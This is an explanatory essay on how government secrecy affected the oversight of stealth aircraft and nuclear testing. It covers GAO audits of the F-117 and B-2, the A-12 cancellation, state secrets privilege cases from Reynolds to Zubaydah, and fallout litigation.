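The law improved oversight by giving Congress a regular list of programs with their costs and schedules. But the secretary of defense could still withhold the most sensitive details from all but a few committee leaders, and the public got no report.

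Secret spending remained common after the law passed. The Pentagon asked for $89.9 billion in classified funding for fiscal 2025, mostly within the Air Force's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some members of Congress have complained that the budget could give a misleading picture of where money goes when one agency requests it and another spends most of it.

Congress also still depended on the Pentagon for accurate figures, but for the Navy's A-12, the Pentagon's own leaders did not have them.

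### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft meant to fly from aircraft carriers. In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract to develop it, with a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion. The companies were supposed to pay any costs above that themselves. This gave them a reason to put off admitting that they would exceed the ceiling, even though the arrangement seemed to protect the taxpayer.

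In April 1990, after the same review of major aircraft that cut the B-2, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was in reasonable shape. About five weeks later, the companies building it told the Navy that its first flight would be late and that the cost would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

The Navy secretary ordered an inquiry by Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, who reported in November that the contractors' regular cost reports had already shown signs of a serious overrun. Analysts had noticed, but the officers managing the program relied on optimistic forecasts and did not pass on a clear warning. Cheney therefore gave Congress a reassuring account that people below him had good reason to doubt.

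The Navy disciplined officers responsible for the A-12 program, and the Pentagon's head of acquisition resigned. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, saying nobody could tell him how much it would cost to finish. The contractors sued, and the case lasted more than twenty years.

Secrecy explains only part of this. Ordinary weapons programs also run late and over budget, and Beach doubted that the pressures behind the optimism were unique to the Navy. But special access rules limited how many people could compare the cost reports with what the managers were saying. Congress had a legal right to cost reports on the aircraft, but that right was of little use if the managers supplied optimistic forecasts. Congress needed someone independent to examine the underlying records, as GAO did after the 1991 Gulf War.

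### Auditing the F-117's war record

The F-117 became famous in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon told Congress in 1992 that 80 percent of the aircraft's bombs had hit their targets. In a 1993 review of US forces, it acknowledged using the success of stealth aircraft and guided bombs to help decide which weapons to buy. Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell asked GAO to examine the claims.

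GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) examines the F-117 wing's own database, which listed 1,677 hits. For 535 of them, almost a third, the record either lacked supporting video or contained something that cast doubt on the hit. In 96 cases there was no video, and in 360 the database recorded that the bomb had missed its aiming point, by as much as 540 feet. Other records carried comments such as "Dud wpn" or "Hit on wrong bunker". Counting only the undisputed hits gave a hit rate of about 55 percent.

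The true rate was probably between 55 and 80 percent. Half of the recorded misses in that group of 360 were by 16 feet or less, and a one-ton bomb that lands 16 feet from a radar will probably wreck it. GAO thought some of the disputed hits had probably been effective but said others should not have counted.

GAO also counted missions on which the aircraft never dropped a bomb. Of 2,271 planned strikes, a quarter failed in this way, mostly because of bad weather. A planner therefore had to multiply two probabilities:

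0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41 and 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

So a planned strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target. In its covering letter to Dingell, GAO called this range the "bomb hit rate" and compared it with the Pentagon's 80 percent. The comparison made the Pentagon's exaggeration look larger than it was, because the Pentagon's figure covered only bombs that pilots had dropped, while GAO's covered planned strikes. The Pentagon conceded in its written comments that GAO's statement "corrects exaggerated information (80 percent hit rate)", but added that the F-117 was still a huge advance in accuracy.

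The manufacturer's claims about the first night of the war were less accurate. Lockheed said that 30 F-117s had struck 37 important targets and caused Iraq's air defenses to collapse. The records showed hits on only 21 of the 37. Military intelligence assessed 11 of the air defense targets and recommended striking 8 of them again. On the fifth day, Air Force intelligence still described the Iraqi system as "down but not out".

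No F-117 was lost or damaged in the war, but GAO questioned how much of that was due to stealth. It argued that any aircraft flying as many missions would most likely have had no losses. This is doubtful, because at the campaign's average rate of 1.7 aircraft lost or damaged per 1,000 strikes, about three would have been lost or damaged in the roughly 1,700 F-117 strikes that dropped bombs. GAO's better argument compared the F-117, which flew only at night, with other aircraft flying at night. The A-10, a much cheaper aircraft without stealth, flew at least as many night strikes, and none were lost or damaged on them.

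Frederick Frostic, a Pentagon official, replied that comparisons were impossible because the advanced weapons had faced the toughest defenses, The Spokesman-Review reported. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in the Air Force Association's Air & Space Forces Magazine, objected that GAO had given the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs did no better than older weapons. These objections to the comparisons between aircraft are fair, but they do not justify the 80 percent figure, which came from the F-117's own records.

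Most of this evidence had been secret for years. GAO issued its full report in July 1996 as a classified document, with a short public summary. When Dingell asked for a review of the classification, the Pentagon decided that about 85 percent of the classified material could be made public.

### The B-2's coatings

The B-2 depends partly on special paint, tape and caulk to absorb radar waves and cover gaps in its surface. GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1997) reported that some of these materials were damaged on every test flight. Repairing them took 39 percent of the 80 maintenance hours that the aircraft needed for each flight hour. At its base in Missouri, the B-2 averaged 124 maintenance hours per flight hour over the year to March 1997, more than double the goal of 60.

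Over the same year, B-2s were able to fly at least some of their missions 66 percent of the time if the condition of their coatings was ignored, but only 26 percent if it was counted. Repairs could take up to 80 hours, and many materials had to cure in a shelter with controlled temperature and humidity. Rain could damage the surface. The Air Force had to drop its plan to operate the early aircraft from foreign bases without shelters.

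By the next year the Air Force planned to spend about $190 million through 2005 to improve the materials and repairs. The program's official cost estimate left out $144 million of that, according to GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1998). The rate including coatings had averaged 36 percent in 1997, against a goal of 77 percent.

The improvements took years. AIN's *USAF Counts the True Cost of B-2 Stealth* (2006) reported that the manufacturer had begun serious work on upkeep costs in 1999 and by 2006 had a spray-on coating that cured in 30 minutes. GAO deserves only part of the credit, since the Air Force's own testers had found the problems, but its reports gave the numbers to the public and the people funding the program. The Air Force said that $54 million Congress had added to the 1998 budget would go toward better stealth materials.

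### What the secrecy bought

The military case for secrecy was strong on some points. A Soviet engineer who knew the F-117's shape in 1981 could have started calculating its radar cross-section at different wavelengths seven years before the Pentagon released a picture. Planners can use an accurate cross-section to work out how closely to space their radars. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On Stealthy Wings* (1989) reported that officials were confident Soviet radar would lag behind the B-2.

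But the Pentagon had acknowledged the F-117 more than two years before using it against Iraq. Knowing that the aircraft existed, and what it looked like, did not let Iraq stop it. Serbian forces did shoot one down in 1999, which is consistent with the physics, since stealth shortens the distance at which radar can detect an aircraft but does not reduce it to zero.

Keeping the budget secret was much less useful, because an outsider who knew the B-2 would cost $70 billion still could not calculate its radar cross-section. Lawrence Skantze, a former general who had run Air Force procurement and research, said that the funding alone revealed no technology. Welch said in 1989 that the Air Force had wanted to protect only the stealth technology, and that none of it had come out despite all the recent disclosures about the bomber.

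GAO's figures on the coatings are a harder case, because any enemy could learn from them that few B-2s were fully ready to fly and that the bombers could not easily operate from foreign bases, though they did not reveal how to detect the aircraft.

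## Secret aircraft in court: the B-29 crash, Area 51 and the A-12

Auditors with security clearances could examine the B-2 and the F-117 for Congress. People who believed a secret aircraft program had injured them or cost them money had to go to court, where the government could use the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence. It used the privilege against the widows of men who died on a test flight, workers at a secret base, and the companies developing the A-12.

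### The B-29 crash

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off with nine crew members and four civilian observers aboard to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians. The civilians' widows sued under the Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the three surviving crew members' statements to investigators.

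The district judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the Air Force to hand over the papers. The secretary of the Air Force responded by formally claiming privilege, saying that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The judge advocate general, a senior Air Force lawyer, swore that releasing the papers would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the surviving crew members testify about anything not classified.

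Kirkpatrick then ordered the government to show him the papers so he could check whether they contained secrets, but it refused. The Air Force maintained that only the government, not the judiciary, could decide what to withhold, according to the ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953*. Kirkpatrick therefore treated the Air Force's negligence as proved and awarded the widows damages, and an appeals court upheld the award.

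The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which set out the procedure that courts still follow. The head of the department must formally claim the state secrets privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosing the evidence would expose military secrets, without forcing the government to reveal them. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no amount of need can overcome the privilege.

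The justices modeled this rule on the right against self-incrimination. A judge cannot make a witness answer a question just to check that the answer is incriminating, and so must decide from the question and its setting. The Court held that, likewise, a judge who can see the danger of disclosure from the circumstances should not insist on reading a secret document, even alone in chambers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a judge can read an accident report alone without revealing it to a foreign government, whereas a witness who confesses to a judge has already told the state that might prosecute.

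The Court thought the report would probably mention the secret equipment, since the purpose of the flight was to test it. It also thought the widows had little need for the report, because the surviving crew could explain what had happened and nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash. No judge at any level had read the report.

The crew's testimony was a poor substitute for the accident report. They could describe the fire, but they might not have known what mechanics on the ground had done wrong. And if the secret equipment had nothing to do with the fire, the Air Force could perhaps have released the report with the passages about the equipment blacked out.

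The case went back to Kirkpatrick's court, but the widows settled for 75 percent of the original award before it could go any further.

### What the accident report contained

In early 2000 Judith Loether, whose father died in the crash, learned on the internet that the government had declassified the Air Force's accident records, and she ordered the ones on the B-29. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court*, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. The families blamed errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew.

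The Supreme Court had guessed correctly that the report would mention the equipment. But the Air Force had already acknowledged in court that the plane was on a secret mission to test such equipment, so the mention added little.

The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it refused in June 2003. They then sued again in the district court for the quarter of the award they had never received, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the judges. To overturn a judgment that old, they had to prove "fraud upon the court". The Third Circuit defined this in *Herring v. United States* (2005) as an intentional fraud by an officer of the court that is aimed at the court itself and actually deceives it. Because their claim rested on perjury, the families also had to show that the Air Force's sworn statements could not reasonably be read as true.

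The dispute was over what "its" meant in the secretary's objection to "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families argued that it referred to the electronic equipment. In that case he had misled the judges, because the report contained almost nothing about how the equipment worked. But if "its" referred to the airplane, his statement could be true, because a report on an engine fire describes how a B-29 works. The appeals judges thought the airplane was the more natural meaning, and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in the 1950s. The families lost, and a last petition to the Supreme Court also failed.

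The government argued that papers that look trivial today may have been sensitive half a century earlier, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Third Circuit agreed that nobody could now say with certainty which small details would have interested a Soviet spy. Its examples from the report included the name of the electronics squadron and the mission's need for a plane able to fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The argument is fair for details of the mission but weaker for details of the bomber, since the Soviet Union had already built its own copy of the B-29 by 1948.

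The 2005 ruling decided only that the Air Force's statement could have been true, not that releasing the report would have been dangerous. In 1953, nobody outside the government could test whether it would be.

### The workers at Area 51

The Air Force has a base near Groom Lake, in the Nevada desert, that most people call Area 51. In the 1990s, government lawyers referred to it only as an "operating location". *The Secrets At Area 51*, Leiby's 1997 *Washington Post* report, describes former workers who alleged that crews there burned truckloads of resins, paints and solvents from building stealth aircraft. About twice a week from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, they said, crews doused the materials with jet fuel and burned them in open trenches. Some men then climbed in to make sure everything had burned, according to the workers.

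The workers reported breathing trouble, cancers and hard scales on their skin. Robert Frost, a sheet-metal foreman, died at 57 of a liver disease that doctors linked to smoke containing dioxin. He had filed a claim for a week's lost wages, about $300. His employer defeated it after a superintendent testified that no burning had ever happened at the base.

In 1994 Frost's widow, Helen, and several workers using pseudonyms sued the Air Force. A related suit against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) became known as *Kasza v. Browner*, after Stella Kasza, whose husband had worked at the base and died of cancer in 1995. Both suits relied on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 law that requires federal agencies to list their hazardous-waste sites, the EPA to inspect them, and the government to publish the results. The plaintiffs wanted to know what they had breathed so that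 doctors could treat them, and they wanted the military to admit that the burning was wrong. They did not ask for damages.

The Air Force refused almost every request for information. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, claimed the privilege over ten categories of information, including the base's missions, its budget and "security sensitive environmental data", according to the Ninth Circuit's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998). She relied on the "mosaic theory", the idea that an enemy can combine harmless facts to work out a secret. She explained that foreign intelligence services collect soil, air and water samples because analysis can reveal what a military site is doing. Leiby reports that the Air Force would not even confirm that the base had batteries or vehicle fuel, although anyone on a nearby road could see buses taking people there.

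Widnall's argument about samples is plausible because the coatings on stealth aircraft were secret, and chemical residue from a burn pit might have helped a rival identify their ingredients. But a rival could probably learn little from the presence of a car battery.

This time the district judge and then the three appeals judges read classified declarations from Widnall and an Air Force general, and all four found the claim justified. The workers' lawyer, law professor Jonathan Turley, could not see or answer those declarations. A court order also sealed Turley's campus office because the government said his files contained classified documents.

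The district judge ruled that the privilege barred any evidence about whether the base had hazardous waste. Every claim against the Air Force depended on the presence of such waste, so the workers could not prove any of them. The Ninth Circuit agreed and added that the subject of the suit was a state secret, so the case could not continue. Later in 1998, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

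The suit against the EPA achieved more. A few months after the workers sued, the agency inspected the base for the first time, from December 1994 to March 1995. It showed its report to Nevada officials who had the necessary clearances and signed an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. The district judge accepted that the lawsuit had brought this about, and also ruled that the hazardous-waste law made no exception for classified information, so the EPA had to publish the report unless the president exempted the base.

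President Clinton granted an exemption on September 29, 1995. It lifted only the duty to disclose classified information to unauthorized people, so the other hazardous-waste rules still applied. An exemption lasts one year. President Bush renewed this one in 2002 in nearly identical words (White House, 2002). *Presidents and DoD Hide Behind Secrecy Shield at Area 51*, by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group that had helped Helen Frost investigate, reports that he renewed it again in 2003 and 2004.

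Judge A. Wallace Tashima agreed that the workers had to lose but objected to part of the appeals court's reasoning. Congress had made the president responsible for secrecy under the hazardous-waste law and required the president to renew each exemption yearly and report it to Congress. Tashima argued that a department head should not be able to withhold the same information through the privilege, which never has to be renewed or reported. His argument would not have changed this case, because the president's exemption covered everything the Air Force was withholding.

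The public still does not know what the crews burned or whether it caused the illnesses. The Justice Department opened and later closed a criminal investigation, and the Ninth Circuit opinion mentions no findings. Leiby's account of the burning comes from the workers, their families and their lawyer, who all had a stake in the case. Cancer in an old man can have many causes, but a doctor with a list of the chemicals could have judged how likely a connection was. Even the EPA's report may not answer these questions, because the inspection began after the burning had reportedly stopped.

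### The A-12 contract

After Cheney canceled the A-12, the Navy ended the contract, saying General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had defaulted. By then the two contractors had spent $3.88 billion, of which the Navy had paid $2.68 billion. The Navy demanded $1.35 billion back for work it had never accepted, and the contractors wanted the remaining $1.2 billion. About $2.55 billion therefore depended on whether the contractors had defaulted.

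The contractors argued that their delays were excusable because the government had not shared what it knew about making stealth aircraft. It had learned a lot from the F-117 and the B-2, and a contracting rule forbids the government to withhold vital information that a contractor could not easily discover. To prove their claim, the contractors needed to find out what the government had known.

The government gave the contractors more access than it had given the Area 51 workers. Ten members of their legal team could see secret information about both aircraft, and four of them could see the most sensitive parts. But in March 1993 a former Navy official, answering questions from both sides, revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Copies of the transcript circulated widely, and public court filings quoted it, before security officials noticed a month later. A witness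 made further unauthorized disclosures that July, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), as reproduced by FindLaw.

The Air Force warned that even innocent questions could reveal secret programs, and the trial court stopped the inquiry into what the government had known. Both sides had enough evidence to argue a persuasive case, but the court feared that any ruling "would be a sham" with so many important facts hidden. In 1996 it awarded the contractors $1.2 billion on other grounds, and an appeals court overturned the award. By 2009 the Navy had won in the lower courts, which had never ruled on whether the contractors' defense was true.

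In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Navy could not recover its $1.35 billion and the contractors could not collect their $1.2 billion. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion treated the problem as a matter of contract law and applied the rule from the Civil War spy case, in which the Court had refused to hear a dispute over a secret contract. A court could not fairly hear the government's claim while secrecy prevented it from hearing the contractors' answer. It also could not safely award the contractors money, because without the secret facts it could not tell whether they would have lost money on the contract anyway.

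Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity". He suggested that contractors on secret projects protect themselves by negotiating when the government pays them and how much. The ruling applies only when the defense has enough evidence behind it to be plausible.

The Court had assumed that the government had a duty to share its knowledge and left the lower courts to decide whether it did, but the parties settled first. The Justice Department's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation* announced that each company would give the Navy about $200 million in goods or services, including three aircraft from Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas. The combined total was about 30 percent of what the Navy had demanded in 1991, excluding interest. The settlement came after 23 years, five trials and three appeals.

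Leaving both sides where they stand is tolerable when each already has some of the money. It would not help people like the B-29 widows or the Area 51 workers, because the government wins when a court leaves an injured person where she stands.

### Rulings since 2022

The Supreme Court strengthened the state secrets privilege twice in one week in March 2022, in cases that did not involve weapons. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a Guantánamo detainee known as Abu Zubaydah wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret CIA prison. Polish prosecutors were investigating the prison, and its location in Poland had been widely reported. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that information in the public domain can still be privileged (Medill on the Hill, *Supreme Court rules government can withhold information about alleged CIA black site*, 2022). He reasoned that testimony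 from people who had worked for the CIA would amount to official confirmation, which could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services.

Seven justices accepted the claim of privilege, and six voted to end the case. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor, who usually disagree, dissented together and accused the government of using the privilege to avoid embarrassment, according to SCOTUSblog. Breyer left open whether Zubaydah could ask for different evidence, as Pohlman (2023), in *United States v. Husayn, aka [Abu] Zubaydah on State Secrets*, points out.

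The next day the Court decided *FBI v. Fazaga*, a suit by Muslims who said that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a procedure for judges to review whether electronic surveillance was lawful, and an appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege. The justices unanimously disagreed, partly because the act never mentions the privilege, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022). Tashima had raised a similar question about the hazardous-waste law, which does not mention the privilege either, so his argument is now harder to make. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, had been one of the three appeals judges who rejected the B-29 families' claim in 2005.

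*Fazaga* was a narrow decision. Howe notes in *Government can invoke state secrets privilege in lawsuit alleging unlawful surveillance* that it left broader questions about the surveillance act undecided. Lower courts have continued to apply the privilege to business disputes, such as the suit over identification software that Law360 reported.

### The case for the privilege, and how to reform it

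The A-12 case is the best evidence for the privilege. Both sides had cleared lawyers, the government cooperated to a degree, and secrets still leaked twice in five months. Refusing to answer can also reveal something. Scalia noted that the government kept claiming the privilege after it had shown the contractors material on the F-117 and the B-2, which suggested that it had other secret stealth programs. Judges are also not trained to recognize which details would help a foreign engineer. If the government lost every case in which it withheld evidence, a plaintiff with a weak claim could demand secrets in the hope of a settlement.

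The main objection to the state secrets privilege is that the department being sued decides what to claim as secret, and the B-29 papers described that department's negligence. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against using the privilege to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but government officials apply the policy themselves.

Reformers have long wanted judges to read the disputed documents routinely. The State Secrets Protection Act, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 2008, would have required this, but Congress did not pass it. A judge who had read the B-29 report in 1950 could have seen that most of it was about negligence and asked the Air Force why it could not release that part. But the Area 51 judges read secret material, heard only the government's explanation of it, and still ruled for the government.

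Cleared lawyers for the plaintiffs would help with that problem because they could challenge the explanation. Turley could have asked why a list of toxic chemicals was as dangerous as a soil sample. More people would know the secrets, and the A-12 leaks make this a serious worry. But those leaks came from a witness at an unclassified deposition, and nobody checked the transcript before it circulated. A court could hold such sessions in a secure room and keep the transcripts secret until security officials had reviewed them. Two problems are harder to solve. The government grants the clearances, so it could keep out a lawyer it disliked, and a cleared lawyer could not tell clients what the documents contained.

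The third proposal is to replace secret evidence with a safer substitute. Criminal courts already do this under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, which lets a judge accept a summary of a secret document or a statement admitting the facts it would prove. If the government still withholds something the defendant needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. In *Reynolds* the Supreme Court refused to apply a similar penalty to civil cases, reasoning that the government had not started the lawsuit and had agreed to let people sue it only on certain terms.

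Officials have little reason to write a useful summary unless they face some penalty for failing to. But a substitute would have suited the Area 51 workers, who mostly wanted medical help. The government could have given their doctors the names of the toxic substances in the smoke without saying which aircraft parts they came from. It could also have accepted Turley's suggestion that military doctors with clearances treat the workers for free.

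## Nuclear weapons: fallout, secrecy by law and a cleared panel

The Area 51 workers could not prove what they had breathed because the evidence stayed on a closed base. Evidence from nuclear tests was much harder to contain. American law made a bomb design secret from the moment anyone thought of it, but every open-air test scattered radioactive dust, called fallout, over other people's land, boats and cattle. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both ran the tests and told the public how dangerous the fallout was, but outsiders could check its claims by collecting samples.

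### The Bravo test

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers had predicted. The cloud rose almost 35 km, and the wind carried radioactive debris over inhabited islands. The military evacuated 236 islanders over the next few days. On March 11 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that they had received some radiation but had no burns and were well. Soon afterwards many developed burns and lost hair.

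A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was about 80 miles from the explosion, outside the danger zone the United States had declared, when ash began falling on its 23 crew. They reached port two weeks later with radiation sickness, and one died in September. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone.

The Japanese scientists who examined the boat did not need the AEC's records. The mixture of radioactive substances from a nuclear explosion decays at a predictable rate, which a US government handbook had published in 1950:

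dose rate ∝ (time since the explosion)^(−1.2)

Fallout's radiation rate falls about tenfold whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold. If an inspector measures 0.1 roentgens per hour on a ship's deck after two weeks, the rate seven hours after the explosion would have been about a hundred times higher, or 10 roentgens per hour. Adding up the falling rate over the rest of the two weeks gives about 200 roentgens, enough to make a sailor seriously ill. This calculation uses no secret information, though the real dose would depend on how much ash the crew washed off and how long they spent below deck.

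Chemists also found uranium-237 in the ash, an isotope that forms when very fast neutrons hit ordinary uranium. From this the physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that the bomb's designers had surrounded its hydrogen fuel with ordinary uranium, which supplied much of the energy and most of the fallout. The AEC had not disclosed this design. Soviet scientists could have drawn the same conclusion from similar ash, so the AEC had a real secret to worry about, but refusing to discuss the health risk did nothing to protect that secret.

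In the United States, the best-known independent estimates came from Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project and was by then a consultant. In the November 1954 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he used published data to warn that fallout from one such bomb could endanger people over thousands of square miles.

The government's scientists had better data but still had to fill large gaps. *The Pacific Incident* maps Bravo's fallout using instrument readings taken three feet above the ground on the islands. It also uses these readings to estimate doses over the sea, and describes those estimates as much less certain.

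The AEC released its own account of the fallout pattern in February 1955, nearly a year after the test. Strauss (1955) reported that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so badly that people there might have needed prompt evacuation or shelter to survive. Lapp had been right about the scale of the danger, and cities had needed that information to plan how to protect people in a nuclear war.

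### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

The next argument was about small amounts of fallout over many years. Strontium-90, a substance in fallout, loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It fell on pastures where cows ate it, and children drank it in milk and stored it in their bones and teeth because the body treats it like calcium. The AEC had studied strontium-90 in human bones since 1953, at first in secret.

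Outsiders could sample milk and teeth without anyone's permission. Consumers Union, which tests products for shoppers, bought milk in dozens of cities and published the results in 1959. Scientists and other residents of St. Louis formed the Committee for Nuclear Information, which decided in December 1958 to collect baby teeth, according to the PeaceVoice opinion piece *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*.

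Teeth had two advantages over bones. Children lose them anyway, and the crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and in the first year or so of life, then changes little. The strontium-90 in a tooth lost years later therefore still reflects the diet of the mother and baby while the crown was forming, so researchers could group teeth by year of birth and see whether the level was rising.

Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the survey with scores of women volunteers, who organized "Tooth Roundups" in schools and cataloged tens of thousands of teeth a year. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory at Washington University opened in 1961 with grants from the federal Public Health Service, and its radiation counter had shielding made from the hull of a First World War battleship. The survey collected 320,000 teeth in all, according to Alvarez and Mangano (2022).

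The best-known result is that St. Louis children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that levels were higher in St. Louis than in most of the American and Canadian areas studied. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) notes that the level fell sharply after large-scale atmospheric testing ended.

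These results are often credited with bringing about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, from the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, for example, describes the survey's findings as leading to the treaty. But the 50-fold figure cannot have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 were still babies when the Senate voted and did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. Senators could have seen the early results, published in *Science* in 1961, which showed levels rising among children born in the early 1950s. Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

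The survey probably helped, since it gave parents a reason to care about tests in distant places. But President Kennedy already wanted a test ban, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments other reasons to agree to one. Alvarez and Mangano, who admire the survey, acknowledge that the treaty did not slow the buildup of weapons. Testing moved underground, so much less fallout escaped for outsiders to measure.

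The survey measured exposure reliably but could not show how many children became ill. Scientists still disagreed about whether small doses of radiation were harmless or carried a small risk that added up across millions of people.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress had stronger rights over the AEC than it later had over stealth aircraft. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had its own cleared staff and could propose laws to both chambers.

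Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held public hearings on fallout in 1957, chaired by Representative Chet Holifield, at which both Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) scientists and their critics testified. One witness, the geneticist Edward Lewis, had just published evidence that the risk of leukemia rose in proportion to the radiation dose, with no sign of a safe level. The hearings did not settle that question, but they showed that the AEC's reassurances rested on assumptions that other experts disputed. Holifield wrote afterwards that the AEC's approach to the danger seemed to amount to a party line: "play it down". In 1959 the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, released a Defense Department finding that fallout was coming down from the upper atmosphere much faster than the AEC had assumed, and so had less time to decay before it reached people.

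The committee also did useful work in secret. In 1960 some members visited NATO bases in Europe and were alarmed at how lightly American nuclear weapons were guarded on allied aircraft, a problem outsiders could not have found by sampling the air. They took their concerns to Kennedy, who in 1962 ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe.

Critics charged that the committee had become an advocate for the program it was supposed to oversee, and they had good evidence. Senator Brien McMahon, an early chairman, lobbied President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee regularly pressed the AEC to produce more weapons and promoted nuclear submarines and power stations. Holifield strongly supported nuclear power. Other members of Congress, who lacked the same access, had little basis for challenging the committee's judgment. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, three years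 after voting to break up the AEC and separate its safety regulators from its weapons builders.

The committee was most critical over fallout, probably partly because independent scientists could bring their own data. A committee that hears only from the people running a program can have full information and still share all their assumptions.

### The sheep ranchers

In 1953 thousands of sheep and newborn lambs died after grazing near the Nevada site where the AEC was testing bombs. The AEC concluded that fallout was not to blame. David, McRae and Kern Bulloch sued along with other owners, and in *Bulloch v. United States* (1955) Judge A. Sherman Christenson of the U.S. District Court for Utah let the case go forward. He ruled that the owners could not sue over the decision to hold the tests, but that the government might be liable for carrying them out carelessly.

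At the 1956 trial, Christenson in effect found the AEC negligent. According to his later opinion in *Bulloch v. United States*, the AEC had given the herders no warning and had not tried to find out where the sheep were. The owners still lost, because the experts testified that cold weather, poor food and common diseases had killed the animals.

In 1979 Congress held hearings on the health effects of the Nevada tests, and the owners learned things they had not known at the trial. They sued again in 1981, and the following year Christenson ruled that government lawyers had committed fraud on his court. The dispute was about two pieces of evidence.

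The first was a report comparing the Utah sheep with sheep that AEC scientists in Washington state had fed radioactive iodine. It said the Utah sheep showed no sign of the same damage. But in the experiments, lambs exposed in the womb were born weak and died young, as many Utah lambs had, and the report cited this work without describing it. The second was a written answer to the owners' lawyers, who had asked whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with its conclusion. The government replied that it knew of no one who "now" disagreed. But one of its veterinarians testified in the second case that he had never changed his opinion that radiation might have contributed.

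In *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), the Tenth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling by five votes to two. The majority found no evidence of fraud. They said the experimental data had been public since 1953, the owners had received everything they asked for, and the key difference was that the Utah ewes had normal thyroids, which radioactive iodine would have damaged. They also defined fraud on the court narrowly, excluding false documents and perjury. The dissenters replied that Christenson had heard both trials and was best placed to judge whether someone had deceived him. They quoted his remark that the AEC held "a virtual monopoly of knowledge" in the 1950s compared with the owners, their lawyers and the court.

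The majority's point about the public data is weaker than it looks, because to use the data the owners' lawyers would have had to look up a technical report cited in a footnote and realize that weak lambs mattered as well as thyroids. Few people outside the AEC could have told them that the lambs mattered.

This does not establish that fallout killed the sheep. The majority noted that the sheepdogs and horses had no reported ill effects, and a laboratory at the University of Utah found that the sheep had been exposed but not acutely harmed. Harold Knapp, a former AEC scientist and the owners' main witness, argued that the sheep had died of radiation damage to their intestines after eating contaminated plants. By then no physical evidence was left to test. Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States* repeats a claim by Kern Bulloch's wife that an AEC lawyer had privately admitted the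 radiation killed the sheep, but this is a second-hand recollection from an interested party.

### The cancer cases

In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people sued over cancers they blamed on the Nevada tests. In 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins decided 24 of the claims as test cases and found the government liable in ten, most of them leukemia cases. He ruled that officials had failed to warn people living downwind, measure their exposure properly, or teach them simple precautions such as washing off the dust.

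Proving the cause was even harder than with the sheep, because leukemia caused by radiation looks the same as any other. Jenkins used each person's estimated dose, age and type of cancer to judge whether radiation had probably been a substantial factor. His approach was reasonable, but the doses were uncertain, partly because the AEC had measured them badly.

In 1987 the Tenth Circuit threw out the awards without deciding whether the tests had caused the cancers. The Tort Claims Act does not let people sue over officials' policy judgments, even careless ones, and the court held that this rule covered the AEC's decisions about warnings and monitoring. In 1990 Congress apologized and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain areas downwind and developed one of a list of diseases, without requiring them to prove that the tests had caused their illness.

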